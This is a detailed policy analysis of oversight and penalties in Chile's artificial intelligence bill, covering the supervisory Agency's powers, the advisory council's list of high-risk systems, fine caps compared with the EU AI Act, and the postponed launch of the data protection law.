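# Oversight and penalties in Chile's artificial intelligence bill (Boletín 16821-19)

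## Who would supervise AI under the bill, 2024 to 2025

Chile has no general law on artificial intelligence. On 7 May 2024 the government of President Gabriel Boric sent a bill to create one (Boletín 16821-19) to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress. The bill follows the European Union's AI Act in requiring makers and users of AI to take more precautions the more harm a use could do. The country's Personal Data Protection Agency (the Agency) would carry out inspections and impose fines, and a new advisory council on AI would advise the Science Minister. Neither body existed when the government filed the bill. The Chamber passed a shorter version in October 2025 and sent it to the Senate. In November 2026 a Senate committee set 4 December as the preliminary deadline for amendments, and the government was expected to present its announced replacement for the whole bill by then,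 according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas*. The bill's versions differ considerably on who would supervise AI.

### The bill in outline

The President's explanation and the original articles stand together in Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República* (2024). Article 5 of that 2024 text sorts uses of AI into four levels:

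- Unacceptable risk: uses incompatible with fundamental rights, such as subliminal manipulation that damages health or social scoring that leads to unfair treatment. The bill bans them.
- High risk: systems that could harm health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment or consumers, especially if they fail or people misuse them.
- Limited risk: systems that carry a minor risk of manipulating, deceiving or misleading the people who deal with them.
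- No evident risk: everything else.

The bill's duties fall on "operators", which include providers, deployers, importers, distributors and providers' authorised representatives. A provider develops a system to market it or put it into service, and a deployer uses one for anything other than private purposes. State bodies can be providers or deployers, and the bill covers companies abroad if people use the system's output in Chile. If a bank in Santiago scored borrowers with a foreign firm's software, the bank would be a deployer, the firm would be a provider, and the Chilean supervisor would oversee both.

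A Chilean bill starts in one chamber, where a committee studies it. Members vote first on the idea of legislating (approval in general) and then on each article. The other chamber follows the same steps, and if it changes the text, the chamber of origin must accept the changes or negotiate. This bill began in the Chamber of Deputies' committee on the future, science and technology, which was already considering another AI bill.

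### The commission that deputies proposed in 2023

Eight deputies had filed that earlier bill, Boletín 15869-19, on 24 April 2023. Pulso Legislativo FADMED's *Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), a fact sheet from the Catholic University's medical faculty, records that Congress had merged it with the government's bill by August 2024.

*Proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (Lagomarsino et al., 2023), the deputies' bill, proposed a very different supervisor, a National AI Commission inside the Science Ministry, with the minister as chair and six unpaid members. The science committee of each chamber and the council of university rectors would each recommend two members. Nobody could develop, sell, distribute or use an AI system in Chile without the Commission's prior authorisation. Applicants would submit technical documentation, and the Commission could run its own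 tests and would have 60 days to approve, refuse or comment. Its certificates would last five years, and any substantial change to a system would require a new application.

This scheme looks unworkable. The motion defined a user as any person or company that uses an AI system, so, read literally, it required every office with a chatbot to get a certificate from the Commission, a part-time body of seven. It also set a fine without naming a body to impose it. Still, the Commission would have reviewed each system before it reached the public. The government's 2024 bill gave up that review and has no licensing step. Operators assess their own compliance, and the supervisor becomes involved afterwards.

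### Why the government chose the Agency

The government gave one reason for its choice in the message, arguing that because any AI system runs on data, the authority in charge of personal data should monitor AI and punish breaches. At that point the authority was only a proposal in a data protection bill still before Congress (Boletín 11.144-07), so the AI bill could refer to it only by description. Congress created the Agency seven months later, in December 2024, through Law 21.719. In November 2026 the Chamber approved postponing that law to October 2027, according to El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026).

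The argument from data works well for part of the bill. Building face recognition databases from images scraped off the internet, which article 6 bans, is a data protection problem, and so is sorting people by sensitive biometric traits. But the argument concerns data in general, while the Agency deals with personal data. Software that balances an electricity grid can run on sensor readings that contain no personal data, yet the 2024 text still counts threats to safety and the environment as high risk. Supervising such software requires engineering expertise more than knowledge of privacy law. In its message, the government did not compare the Agency with alternatives such as a separate AI authority or the regulators that already oversee banks, medicines and electricity.

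Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara (2025), three academics at the Catholic University, warn in *Ley de Inteligencia Artificial* that a single framework law can neglect the criteria specific to each regulated field. They also report other critics' view that Chile, with a small industry and fewer resources than the leading countries, needs simpler rules in the areas that matter most, and that Congress should consider whether anyone could realistically supervise each area. If that is right, the problem is less the Agency itself than the range of subjects one supervisor would have to understand.

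### What the Agency could do under article 19

Article 19 of the 2024 text puts the Agency in charge of enforcing the law and its implementing regulation, which the Science Ministry would issue later by decree. The article gives the Agency four functions.

The Agency would supervise compliance and could demand any information it needs to do so from any operator. This power covers operators at every risk level and requires no prior suspicion. Trade secrets would not obviously block a request, since under article 23 anyone who obtains confidential material, including source code, while applying the law must protect it. However, article 19 does not expressly allow the Agency to enter premises or test systems, so it would depend heavily on what operators chose to write down and hand over.

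The supervisory authority would also determine whether infringements had occurred. To do so, it could summon the operator, its legal representatives, managers, advisers and employees, and anyone else who took part in the relevant events or knows about them. The last group matters because the person who understands why a model malfunctioned may well work for a supplier rather than the company under investigation.

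The sanctions are fines of up to 20,000 UTM (an inflation-indexed unit of account in pesos) for the most serious breaches. Article 19 refers to article 24 for the sanctions, but article 24 lists the infringements and article 25 sets the fines. The Agency may sanction "natural or legal persons", but the definitions of provider and deployer list State bodies separately from natural and legal persons. A ministry's lawyers could therefore argue that the Agency may inspect the ministry but not fine it.

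Finally, the Agency would resolve requests and complaints from affected persons. The 2024 text defines an affected person as an individual or group of individuals who suffered harm from exposure to an AI system. A job applicant whom a screening program unfairly rejected would qualify, but a consumer association that merely suspected the program of bias would not. The association could still report the matter, which might lead the Agency to open a case.

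The Agency's powers listed in article 19 do not expressly include switching a system off. Article 9 requires the operator to deactivate, withdraw or recall a high-risk system that breaks the rules, but nothing in article 19 lets the Agency order the operator to do so. Article 19 also does not give the Agency power to write binding rules. Under article 4, the Agency and the Science Ministry would each issue guidance that reflects the bill's general principles, such as human oversight and non-discrimination.

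### Serious incidents

Under article 13 of the 2024 text, anyone who identifies a serious incident may report it to the Agency, but doesn't have to. If a hospital's triage software misjudged a patient, who then died, the developer, the hospital, a nurse or the family could report it. The Agency would then inform the operator, so that the operator could notify the people affected and take contingency measures. That notification would be due within 72 hours of the provider or deployer learning of the incident.

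A witness reports to the Agency, which then informs the operator, even though the operator often knew first. If nobody reports, the Agency cannot notice when the same product fails in five hospitals. The deputies' 2023 motion was much stricter. Developers, providers and users would have had to notify the Commission, use of the system would have stopped, and the Commission would have had 15 days to lift the suspension or withdraw the authorisation.

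Voluntary reporting has some merit, because a duty to report every serious incident might overwhelm a new agency. The definition covers deaths, grave harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and damage to people, property or the environment, as well as malfunctions that could have had these effects. But the government could have made reporting compulsory for deaths and infrastructure failures and left the rest optional, and it did not explain in the message why all reporting should be optional.

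### The AI council and the list of high-risk systems

Articles 14 to 18 create the Consejo Asesor Técnico de Inteligencia Artificial (the AI council), a permanent body that advises the Science Minister and cannot inspect or fine. The minister, or an official the minister designates, chairs it. Eight members represent state bodies: the ministries responsible for public security, foreign affairs, defence and the economy, the Finance Ministry's digital government office, the telecommunications undersecretariat, the National Cybersecurity Agency and the Agency itself. The Science Minister names the other seven for two-year terms: three academics, two representatives of the technology industry and two of civil society.

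Council members receive no pay. The council needs nine members present to meet and decides by a majority of those present, with the chair breaking ties, so five votes could pass a proposal. The wording does not make clear whether the chair counts towards the quorum. If so, the officials could meet and decide without any outside members. Article 16 bars people from membership if they have certain criminal convictions, lost a public post for misconduct or poor performance, or are dependent on illegal drugs. It contains no rule on conflicts of interest, although industry's two representatives would help decide which products count as high risk.

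That decision is the council's main job. Take software that ranks job applicants. Article 7 defines high risk only in general terms, as a significant risk of harm to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment or consumers. To find out whether the ranking software falls under it, three bodies have to act in turn:

1. The council draws up a proposed list of high-risk and limited-risk systems, which it must update at least every two years.
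2. The Science Ministry fixes the list in the implementing regulation. The same decree sets the minimum content of the duties in article 8, among them risk management, data governance, record-keeping and human oversight.
3. The Agency checks whether the operators of the listed systems comply, and fines those that do not.

The Agency would therefore have little say over what it polices. It would hold one of the council's fifteen seats, and no clause in the 2024 text binds the minister to the council's proposal. If complaints showed that an unlisted kind of software was causing harm, the Agency could only raise the matter with the council. Only the bans in article 6 are specific enough for the Agency to enforce without the decree.

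The timetable adds to this problem, because the law would take effect on the first working day of the year after its publication, while the ministry would have twelve months from publication to issue the regulation. If the law were published in November, it would take effect in January, but the list might not be issued until the following November. Until then, the Agency could enforce little besides the bans.

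The supervising agency would not control other exemptions either. The Defence Ministry would issue a confidential resolution listing the systems exempt on national defence grounds. Any State body could set up a controlled testing space, or sandbox, and participants who followed the agreed plan in good faith would be exempt from fines.

The Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia explained that the government put the detail in a decree because the technology changes quickly. The statute, it said, should set broad and simple standards and leave room for rules below the level of a law. A ministry can amend a decree far faster than Congress can amend a statute, and there is a respectable case for keeping an enforcer from writing the rules it enforces. The weak point is that the council proposes the limits, which is uncomfortable because Article 14 gives it the task of advising on the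 "development, promotion and continuous improvement" of AI in Chile.

Amunátegui and colleagues doubt that such a list can work. They argue that a general-purpose model has no single function by which to classify it, since the same model can draft a poem or assess a loan. The 2024 text partly addresses this problem because article 5 classifies uses rather than models. But article 30 calls for a list of systems, and a council could never list every risky use of a general-purpose model.

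### What the Chamber changed

The Chamber's committee heard more than 35 participants over 2023 and 2024, according to Amunátegui and colleagues, and the government amended its own bill five times. The committee approved a text in May 2025. A slide presentation from June 2025, *Proyecto de Ley que regula el uso de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial*, outlines the supervision planned at that stage. The council appears as a Consejo Asesor Ministerial, a ministerial advisory council of experts from several sectors, although another slide keeps the old name. The Agency's tasks include standards and recommendations as well as inspection, which goes beyond the four functions of article 19. The slides also describe a planned system of coordination with the National Cybersecurity Agency to protect rights and data. In the 2024 text, the cybersecurity agency's only role in supervision was a seat on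 the council.

The full Chamber passed the bill on 13 October 2025, according to *Draft law on AI regulation*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital legislation. By then the bill had shrunk from 31 permanent articles to 18. Amunátegui and colleagues list the contents of the version that reached the Senate: purpose, scope, definitions, principles, risk classification, support for innovation, confidentiality, infringements and sanctions. The list does not include serious incidents or governance, the title that held both the AI council and article 19.

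*Chile's Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill Advances to the Senate*, from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, also lists the advisory council and a dedicated enforcement authority among the proposals that "did not advance". However, according to a Senate summary reported by CNN Chile in November 2026, the bill still creates an institution to supervise compliance, impose fines and audit high-risk systems.

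The Senate's summary is probably the weaker evidence. It is a short description for the public, and it does not fit the 2024 text closely either, since it mentions audits and article 19 does not. CADE's wording is also imprecise, because the Agency was never an authority dedicated to AI. Most of the evidence would make sense if the Chamber dropped the governance title but kept articles 24 and 26 more or less as they were. Those articles are in the title on infringements and sanctions, and in the 2024 text they have the Agency prosecute and decide cases. The council would then have disappeared, and the Agency would have remained as the body that fines, but without article 19's general power to demand information from any operator.

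## What the bill punishes and how a case would run

In the 2024 text, article 24 sorts infringements into three grades and article 25 sets a maximum fine for each. Congress may never adopt this scale. Olmos and Rivera (2026) report in *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA* that the replacement text filed on 4 December 2026 leaves sanctions to sectoral and general laws.

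In late October 2026 one UTM was worth 72,151 pesos and a dollar cost 985.14 pesos, according to BioBioChile's *La inteligencia artificial no espera a Chile* (2026). At those values, which will have moved slightly by December, the maximum fines are:

| Grade | Infringement in the 2024 text | Maximum | Pesos | US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Breaking the transparency duty for limited-risk systems | 5,000 UTM | 361 million | 366,000 |
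| Serious | Breaking the article 8 rules for high-risk systems | 10,000 UTM | 722 million | 732,000 |
| Very serious | Putting a prohibited system into service, or using one | 20,000 UTM | 1,443 million | 1.46 million |

The grade of an infringement depends on the type of system, regardless of the harm. If a hospital ran high-risk triage software without the human oversight that article 8 requires, and patients died, the fine would be capped at 10,000 UTM. The cap would be 20,000 UTM for an employer who tried out a banned mood detector for a week and harmed nobody.

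Harm comes in when the Agency sets the amount. Article 25 lists four factors:

- how long the infringement lasted and what followed from it, given the system's purpose, the number of people affected and the level of harm;
- the operator's size and annual sales;
- what the operator did to reduce the harm;
- how far the operator cooperated with the authorities to put things right.

The Agency must also weigh all other relevant circumstances, so it could consider intent, earlier breaches or profit. But the bill sets no minimum fine, no starting point and no rule for repeat offenders. The bill also leaves unclear whether an employer whose software wrongly rejects 5,000 applicants commits one infringement or 5,000, though the first factor suggests one, since it already covers the number of people affected. Two companies could pay very different fines for similar conduct unless the Agency published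 its own criteria.

Article 21 exempts participants in controlled testing spaces from fines but still makes them compensate anyone they harm. The June 2025 slides, *Proyecto de Ley que regula el uso de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial*, present the scheme as an advantage for small firms and start-ups, which could learn without sanctions. The exemption covers only "potential providers", so a clinic that tried the software on its patients would not be exempt. The State body that runs a testing space does not have to consult the Agency before agreeing on a plan that rules out fines.

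### Duties that carry no fine

Article 25 applies to breaches of the law in general, but it sets fines by grade, and article 24 grades only the conduct in the table. Article 24 leaves out three important duties: switching off or withdrawing a high-risk system that breaks the rules (article 9), monitoring high-risk systems in use, which falls to deployers (article 10), and meeting the 72-hour limit in article 13.

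An authority can normally punish only what a law has already defined as an infringement, so the Agency would have to punish these failures as breaches of article 8, which would sometimes be possible. For example, article 8 requires a risk management system that includes contingency measures, so an operator with no shutdown plan would breach it. An operator that had a good plan but ignored it would be harder to punish, even though its conduct would be worse.

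The bill's graded infringements also do not include refusing to hand over information, even though the power to demand it is the Agency's main investigative tool. The Agency can count poor cooperation against an operator when setting a fine for another infringement, but it may need the missing documents to prove that infringement.

The graded infringements are loosely worded too. For minor ones, article 24 cites article 11, but the detailed duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, and the exceptions to it, are in article 12. Both articles require operators only to "endeavour" (*procurar*) to be transparent, so a company could defend itself by showing that it had tried. Article 5 bans placing prohibited systems on the market or putting them into service, whereas article 24 punishes putting them into service or using them. A distributor who offered one for sale but had not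 yet found a buyer might therefore break the ban without risking a fine.

The bill has other faulty cross-references besides the one in article 19. Article 30 cites the monitoring rule in article 10 where it should cite the duties for limited-risk systems, and a transitional provision mentions a regulation under article 25, which doesn't provide for one. Congress could correct these errors quickly. If it didn't, a company facing a fine of a billion pesos would have a strong incentive to argue about them.

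Fining the State is harder. The procedure in article 26 applies to any operator, which would help the Agency if a ministry claimed that article 19 did not allow fines on State bodies. But even if the Agency won that argument, a ministry has no annual sales on which to base a fine, and paying it would only move public money from one budget to another. Law 21.719 addresses this by fining the head of the public body personally, between 20% and 50% of a month's pay. The 2024 text has no such rule. Amunátegui and colleagues argue that the State is harder to hold responsible afterwards than a company is, and want an audit before a public body commits money to a system.

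It is not clear how much of this the Chamber fixed, because Amunátegui and colleagues' outline of the Chamber's version does not include the amounts of the fines or the wording of the infringements. If the Chamber did drop the titles on serious incidents and governance, it also removed the 72-hour limit and the faulty reference in article 19.

### From complaint to decision

Suppose a call centre buys software that listens to employees and gives each of them an hourly mood score. Article 6 of the 2024 text bans systems that infer people's emotions at work, in education, at borders and in criminal justice. This ban would apply even if the employees consented, because it has no exceptions. The bans on subliminal manipulation and biometric categorisation do have an exception, for authorised therapeutic uses to which people have consented.

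The company might argue about definitions. The bill defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that works from biometric data but, as Amunátegui and colleagues point out, never uses the term again. The ban does not mention biometric data, so it should also cover software that guesses moods from typed messages.

Under article 26, the case would run like this:

1. An employee complains. The Agency may open a case on a complaint or on its own initiative, and it appoints an official to run it.
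2. The Agency sends the company formal charges by post or email, setting out the facts, the rules broken and the supporting evidence.
3. The company has 15 working days to answer and to submit its own evidence.
4. If the two sides dispute facts that matter, the Agency may open a ten-day evidence period. It must accept relevant and necessary evidence that the company asked for in its answer, or give reasons for refusing.
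5. The Agency issues a reasoned decision that answers each defence. If it finds an infringement, it sets the fine in the same decision. The whole procedure may not exceed six months.

The company could get a low fine by switching the software off as soon as the charges arrived and helping the Agency find out what had happened. If it left the software running, the Agency would have no express power to stop it. Article 26 contains no interim measures, and the duty to deactivate in article 9 covers high-risk systems, not prohibited ones. A banned system could therefore keep scoring employees throughout the case against the company. This is the worst gap in the procedure, and one sentence allowing provisional suspension would close it.

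Ten days is very little time for an expert to test a model, though the Agency could request reports before and after that period. The 2024 text sets no starting date for the six-month limit and no consequence for exceeding it, so a company would probably argue that a late decision is void. Article 26 also gives the employee who complained no right to see or reply to the company's answer.

The company that supplied the software would face a separate case, because supplying a prohibited system for its first use is itself an infringement.

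### In court

Anyone harmed by an Agency decision could file an illegality claim with a court of appeals within 15 days of receiving the decision. Article 27 also allows claims against acts that halt a procedure, so the employee might be able to file one if the Agency shelved the complaint.

The claim must identify the decision, the legal rule it breaks and how it breaks it, and where relevant the harm to the claimant. The court may suspend the decision if carrying it out could cause irreparable damage. It then gives the Agency ten working days to report, takes evidence if necessary, and hears the case with priority. It can overturn the finding, or uphold it and change the fine. Because there is no minimum fine and article 25 gives so little guidance, judges would probably set much of the actual scale of fines. The losing side would have ten working days to go to the Supreme Court, which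 would decide without a hearing.

The Constitution requires Congress to consult the Supreme Court on bills that affect the courts' powers. The Court's reply of 21 June 2024, Poder Judicial's *Informe de proyecto de ley que “Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial”* (2024), broadly approves of article 27. The judges compared it with a model they had agreed in 2021 for disputes between citizens and the administration. Chile has around 100 separate procedures for such disputes, and the Court would like special tribunals for them, or at least uniform rules until those exist. The 15-day limit, the power to suspend and the Agency's ten days to report all fit the model. The Court had three main reservations:

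- Which court: the bill sends the claim to the court of appeals where the claimant is domiciled. The Supreme Court would let the claimant choose between the place where the authority took the decision, the place where it had effects and the place of any property involved.
- Correcting defects: a court could reject an incomplete claim outright. The Supreme Court recommended giving the claimant a chance to correct it, and also wanted the first check to cover lateness and the ordinary requirements for a lawsuit.
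- Type of appeal: the bill does not specify whether the Supreme Court would rehear the whole case. The judges preferred to rule out a full appeal and allow only cassation, a review for errors of law or procedure.

The first point matters more for AI than the Court's brief comment suggests. The Agency could fine a firm in California, but if the firm had no domicile in Chile, article 27 would leave it without a court of appeals to turn to, while the Court's model would give it one.

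### Civil claims

Fines would not compensate the call centre's employees, but article 28 would let anyone harmed by the use of an AI system sue the operator. They could seek compensation, an end to the harmful acts, measures to prevent the infringement from continuing, and publication of the judgment in a newspaper at the operator's expense. An employee could therefore ask a civil judge to order the operator to stop, which the Agency could not do. Article 29 applies the summary procedure to these claims, which the Poder Judicial welcomed as quicker. The judges were puzzled that the publication clause applies only where the judgment expressly orders it, since that is true of anything a court orders.

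In the message that accompanied the bill, the Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia describes this as liability for fault, meaning the claimant must show that the operator was careless. Article 28 does not mention fault, so a claimant could try to argue for liability without fault. To avoid this, Amunátegui and colleagues would leave damages to ordinary civil law, require proof of fault and causation, and allow presumptions of fault only in particular sectors. Proving fault and causation would be hard for the employees, who cannot examine how the software works, although a prior finding by the Agency would presumably help them.

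### Are the caps too low or too high?

Law 21.719, as Congress passed it in 2024, sets the same three maximum fines as the AI bill but punishes repeat offenders much more heavily. The Agency may triple their fines. For companies above small and medium size, it may instead impose a fine of up to 2% of annual income for a serious breach and 4% for a very serious one, if that is more than the tripled fine.

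The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, ties fines to turnover from the first offence. Prohibited practices carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties, including those for high-risk systems and transparency, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving the authorities false information. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two figures applies.

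For a retailer with annual sales of $10 billion, the highest possible fines would be:

| Law and breach | Cap | Maximum for this retailer |
|---|---|---|
| AI bill, 2024 text: prohibited system | 20,000 UTM | $1.46 million |
| Law 21.719: very serious breach, first offence | 20,000 UTM | $1.46 million |
| Law 21.719: very serious breach, repeat offence | 4% of annual income | $400 million |
| EU AI Act: prohibited practice | 7% of worldwide turnover | $700 million |

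The retailer earns $1.46 million, the maximum fine, in a little over an hour. If a banned system saved it more than that, paying the fine would be cheaper than obeying the law, and the next fine would have the same cap. Article 25 makes a company's size a factor in setting the fine, but only up to the cap, so it is of little use against a company this big.

Amunátegui and colleagues report worries that the bill could make it harder for Chile to use products developed abroad. A foreign supplier facing a fine based on worldwide sales might decide that such a small market wasn't worth the risk. That is a reason for modest caps, set at a lower percentage than the EU's or based only on Chilean sales, but it doesn't justify a fixed sum that large companies can ignore.

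Small firms have the opposite complaint. Chilean law treats a company as small if its annual sales are no more than 25,000 UF, another inflation-indexed unit, worth 41,231.70 pesos in late October according to BioBioChile. This sales limit is about 1,031 million pesos, which is less than the maximum fine for a prohibited system. A microenterprise sells up to 2,400 UF a year, or 99 million pesos, and its maximum fine for failing to label a chatbot would be more than three times that amount.

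The Agency would presumably never fine a small firm that much, since it must consider size and the bill sets no minimum fine, but the firm's owner can rely only on the Agency's restraint. Under the EU rule, a company at the top of Chile's "small" bracket could be fined up to about $73,000 for a prohibited practice, a twentieth of the Chilean cap. The retailer could be fined up to almost 480 times the Chilean cap.

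Both complaints are therefore right, and a percentage cap with a lower ceiling for small firms would address both. The critics whom Amunátegui and colleagues cite complain more about paperwork and unclear categories than about fines. The 2024 text is more lenient toward small firms on paperwork, because article 8 allows lighter standards for them.

### One act under two laws

The call centre might also break Law 21.719. Diario Oficial's *Ley Núm. 21.719* (2024) classifies biometric data as sensitive, which would matter if the software identified employees by their voices. It also gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions that significantly affect them, with exceptions for contracts, express consent and cases set by law. If the company cut bonuses automatically based on mood scores, it could violate both that right and the AI ban.

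The 2024 text has no rule on whether the Agency could then impose two fines. The general principle against double punishment, *non bis in idem*, bars a second sanction when the person, the facts and the legal ground are all the same. At the call centre the facts differ in part, because recording voices without a lawful basis, inferring moods from them and cutting pay automatically are separate acts. The Agency could probably punish the first and third under Law 21.719 and the second under the AI law. Fines for two very serious infringements would then total up to 40,000 UTM, or about $2.9 million.

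Scraping faces from the internet to build a recognition database is a harder case, because the act that article 6 bans is itself the unlawful processing of personal data. The government chose the Agency precisely because AI depends on data, so it would be awkward for the Agency to argue that the AI law protects more than privacy and therefore punishes a different wrong. A single fine seems better here, and Congress could settle the matter with a clause requiring the Agency to apply only the heavier sanction.

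Such a clause would also change which law the Agency applied. Against a large company that had already broken Law 21.719, the heavier sanction would be the 4% fine, and the AI bill's own scale of fines would matter mainly in cases that involved no personal data.

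## Building the Agency, 2024 to 2026

The Agency that would hear these cases is not yet operating. In late November 2026, almost two years after Congress created it, its governing council had no members, and Congress had just voted to postpone the start of Law 21.719 from 1 December 2026 to 15 October 2027. The Agency's design and its troubled launch both affect whether it could supervise AI as well.

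### The design in Law 21.719

Law 21.719, published in the Diario Oficial on 13 December 2024, makes the Agency an autonomous public corporation with its own legal personality and assets. The Agency deals with the President through the Economy Ministry but is not part of the ministry. The Contraloría General, the State's audit office, examines the Agency's accounts and staffing but does not review its decisions before they take effect.

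A governing council of three full-time members runs the Agency. The President nominates them, and two-thirds of sitting senators must approve them (34 votes in a full Senate of 50). Members need a recognised reputation in data protection. They serve a single six-year term, and one seat comes up for renewal every two years.

Only the Supreme Court can remove a member, and only for incapacity, misconduct or manifest negligence, so a minister could not dismiss members over a fine they imposed. The President, the Chamber or any fifteen deputies may request removal, but a majority of all the Court's sitting judges must agree.

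Conflict-of-interest rules bar members from holding any other job, apart from up to twelve hours of teaching a week, and from helping to lead a political party. Anyone who managed, directed or part-owned a data-processing company in the past year is ineligible, and members' spouses and close relatives may not direct or own shares in such a company. These company restrictions cover only firms whose business is personal data. A member whose brother owned a company selling crane-control software to ports would not break them, though general conflict rules might still require that member to step aside. If Congress gives the Agency power over AI, it should extend the restrictions to AI suppliers.

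The staggered terms protect the Agency less than they seem to, because Chilean presidents serve four years and each would nominate two of the three members after the first round. The two-thirds vote prevents a president from filling the council with allies, but the launch also stalled at that vote.

### Money and staff

The Agency's income is an annual allocation in the State budget, plus any donations, legacies and foreign aid. Fines go to the Treasury, so the Agency does not gain financially from imposing them. However, the government and Congress could cut its only dependable income, the budget allocation.

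The Economy Ministry's budget covers the extra cost of Law 21.719 in its first year, and the Treasury makes up any shortfall. The 2024 text of the AI bill has the same arrangement, but with the Science Ministry's budget. Neither clause sets an amount, and the AI bill's clause does not reserve a share for the Agency. The extra money for AI would therefore come first from a ministry that also has to write the implementing regulation and support the AI council.

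In 2025 a ministerial advisory commission, the Comisión de Implementación de la Ley de Protección de Datos Personales, worked on the Agency's launch. Its *Primer informe de la Comisión de Implementación* (2025), dated 21 July, covered the timetable and the Agency's needs. Macarena Lobos, the minister in charge, read the commission's work on resources and turned down any increase. According to the commission's *Acta decimoquinta sesión* (2025), the minutes of a meeting held around October, Lobos said that public finances were tight. The commission's president replied that its proposal covered only the minimum needed to start the Agency, and hoped that the budget office would reconsider. Lobos repeated that the budget would not change, adding that it had no specific line for the Agency because the Agency did not exist yet.

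This exchange is the best evidence on capacity, because the commission was advising the government rather than campaigning against it. Its minimum covered only the launch of a data protection authority, and supervising AI would cost more.

The commission then heard academics, insurers, retailers and the technology industry. Its *Informe 4* (2026) lists a legal opinion on the Agency's inspection powers among the subjects of November 2025. The subject also matters for AI because article 19 of the AI bill, like Law 21.719, lets the Agency demand documents but does not expressly let it enter premises.

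The agency's employees come under the Labour Code instead of the civil service statute, which should make it easier to recruit engineers. Senior managers must still win a public competition.

### From publication to postponement

Law 21.719 was to take effect on 1 December 2026. Under its original timetable, the President would nominate the Agency's first members in the sixty days before that date, and they would take office only once the law was in force. They would then have ninety days to propose the Agency's statutes, so the Agency would have had to enforce the law before it had hired anyone.

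Congress corrected this in February 2026 with Ley Chile's *Ley 21806* (2026), which brought the council's installation forward to June, according to The Standard CIO's *2026 y la protección de datos* (2026). That article presented it as certain that the regulator would be operating months before it could impose fines.

On 20 May 2026 the Senate rejected the President's three nominees for the Agency's council, Joselyn Biermann, Roberto Godoy and Matías Larraguibel, who fell short of the two-thirds they needed. EU SEE's *Proposal for board members of the Personal Data Protection Agency is rejected*, an alert from a project that monitors conditions for civil society, records that the Agency was therefore still not established just before its deadline. Law 21.719 makes the Senate vote on the first council as a package, so objections to one person can defeat all three. A column in Diario Financiero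 (2026) warned that month that difficulty naming the council threatened the Agency's technical legitimacy.

La República's *Chile evalúa postergar la entrada en vigencia de la Ley de Protección* (2026) reported that by early August the government was considering whether to delay the whole law or only change the Agency. Marcelo Drago, head of the association of data protection professionals and former head of the Transparency Council, opposed a long delay. In a radio interview, Cooperativa's *Expresidente del CPLT criticó eventual postergación de un año* (2026), he accepted six months at most, and only to install the Agency. A week later, in Cooperativa's *Experto criticó retraso de Ley de Datos* (2026), he mainly blamed the State's lack of preparation. He argued that the government should have sent the Senate new names quickly, and that a year's delay rewarded companies that had not prepared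 over those that had.

The government filed its bill in the Senate on 1 September, proposing a new start date of 1 December 2027, according to Carey's *Gobierno ingresa proyecto de ley que posterga en un año* (2026). The other main changes, described in Flisfisch and Vilches's *Novedades Nueva Ley Protección de Datos Personales* (2026), are five council members instead of three, a quorum of three instead of two, and written warnings in the first year, which Law 21.719 already allowed for smaller companies.

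The Senate's constitution committee unanimously approved the bill in general on 20 October. Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026) says the bill is meant to give companies and public bodies more time to adapt and the Agency more time to issue rules. Felipe Harboe, a former senator who co-sponsored the original law, proposed phasing in the law while keeping its substantive rules in force. This would have separated people's rights, many of which they could start using without an Agency, from the fines, which require one.

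Reports differ on the new date because the Senate changed it. The full Senate voted 33 to 6 to replace the government's December date with 15 October 2027, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto que posterga hasta octubre de 2027* (2026). 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026) reported on 18 November that Congress had approved the October date, and the next day El Mostrador described the bill as ready to become law.

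It is less clear whether the delay became law in time. A bill takes effect only after the President promulgates it and the official gazette publishes it, and Congress left the government about twelve days to do both before 1 December. The November reports describe the bill's approval but not its publication. If it was published late, Law 21.719 took effect on schedule without an Agency to apply it.

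No council members were in office when Congress voted, and 24 Horas cites the lack of an Agency as one reason for the delay. The bill provides for their early appointment, and the government wants the Agency to decide before October 2027 how it will apply the law, according to El Mostrador. El Mostrador's column *Ley de Datos Personales* (21 November 2026) argues that the extra ten and a half months make sense if the government uses them to appoint the council, set up the Agency and publish its guidance on time.

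### What five members would change

A five-member council with a quorum of three could lose two members and still meet. With three members and a quorum of two, one vacancy and one conflict of interest would stop the Agency from deciding a case. Five seats may also make it easier for the government and opposition to agree on a list, though they could just as easily divide the seats by party.

In the first council, two members would serve six years, two would serve four and one would serve two. Later presidents would each nominate three or four of the five, so the two-thirds vote remains the main safeguard. That threshold is also hard to reach, since the 33 senators who voted for the delay would have been one vote short of approving a council in a full Senate.

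Expanding the council from three members to five would also raise its pay bill by about 63% under the current pay rule, which gives the president the same pay as an undersecretary and the other members 85% of that. Unless the budget grows too, less will be left for inspectors.

### One agency for two laws

The government chose the Agency because AI depends on data. It can also cite the Agency's difficult launch as a reason not to set up a separate AI authority.

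The four functions in article 19 of the 2024 text closely match four that Law 21.719 gives the Agency, including the power to summon a company's advisers and employees, so the same inspectors could use much the same methods for both.

In some cases the data law would fill gaps in the AI bill. If an employee at the call centre asked the company to stop processing recordings of her voice and it refused, she could complain to the Agency. In justified cases, the Agency can suspend the processing of her data after hearing the company. The AI bill has no equivalent. The suspension would cover only her data, but if enough of her colleagues did the same, the mood-scoring system would have few recordings left to analyse.

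Law 21.719 already contains a rule on double punishment, so the AI bill may not need its own. Under article 37, if the same facts and legal grounds fall under several laws, only the heaviest sanction applies. A single agency could apply that rule in one decision, whereas two agencies would first have to agree on which of them would handle the case.

The main objection to giving the Agency this role is that some AI failures, such as an error in the software that balances an electricity grid, involve no personal data. Law 21.719 defines the Agency's purpose as protecting privacy and personal data, requires its binding rules to relate strictly to personal data, and allows its council to consist entirely of privacy lawyers. But it also allows other laws to give the Agency more functions, so the obstacle is a lack of expertise rather than a lack of legal power.

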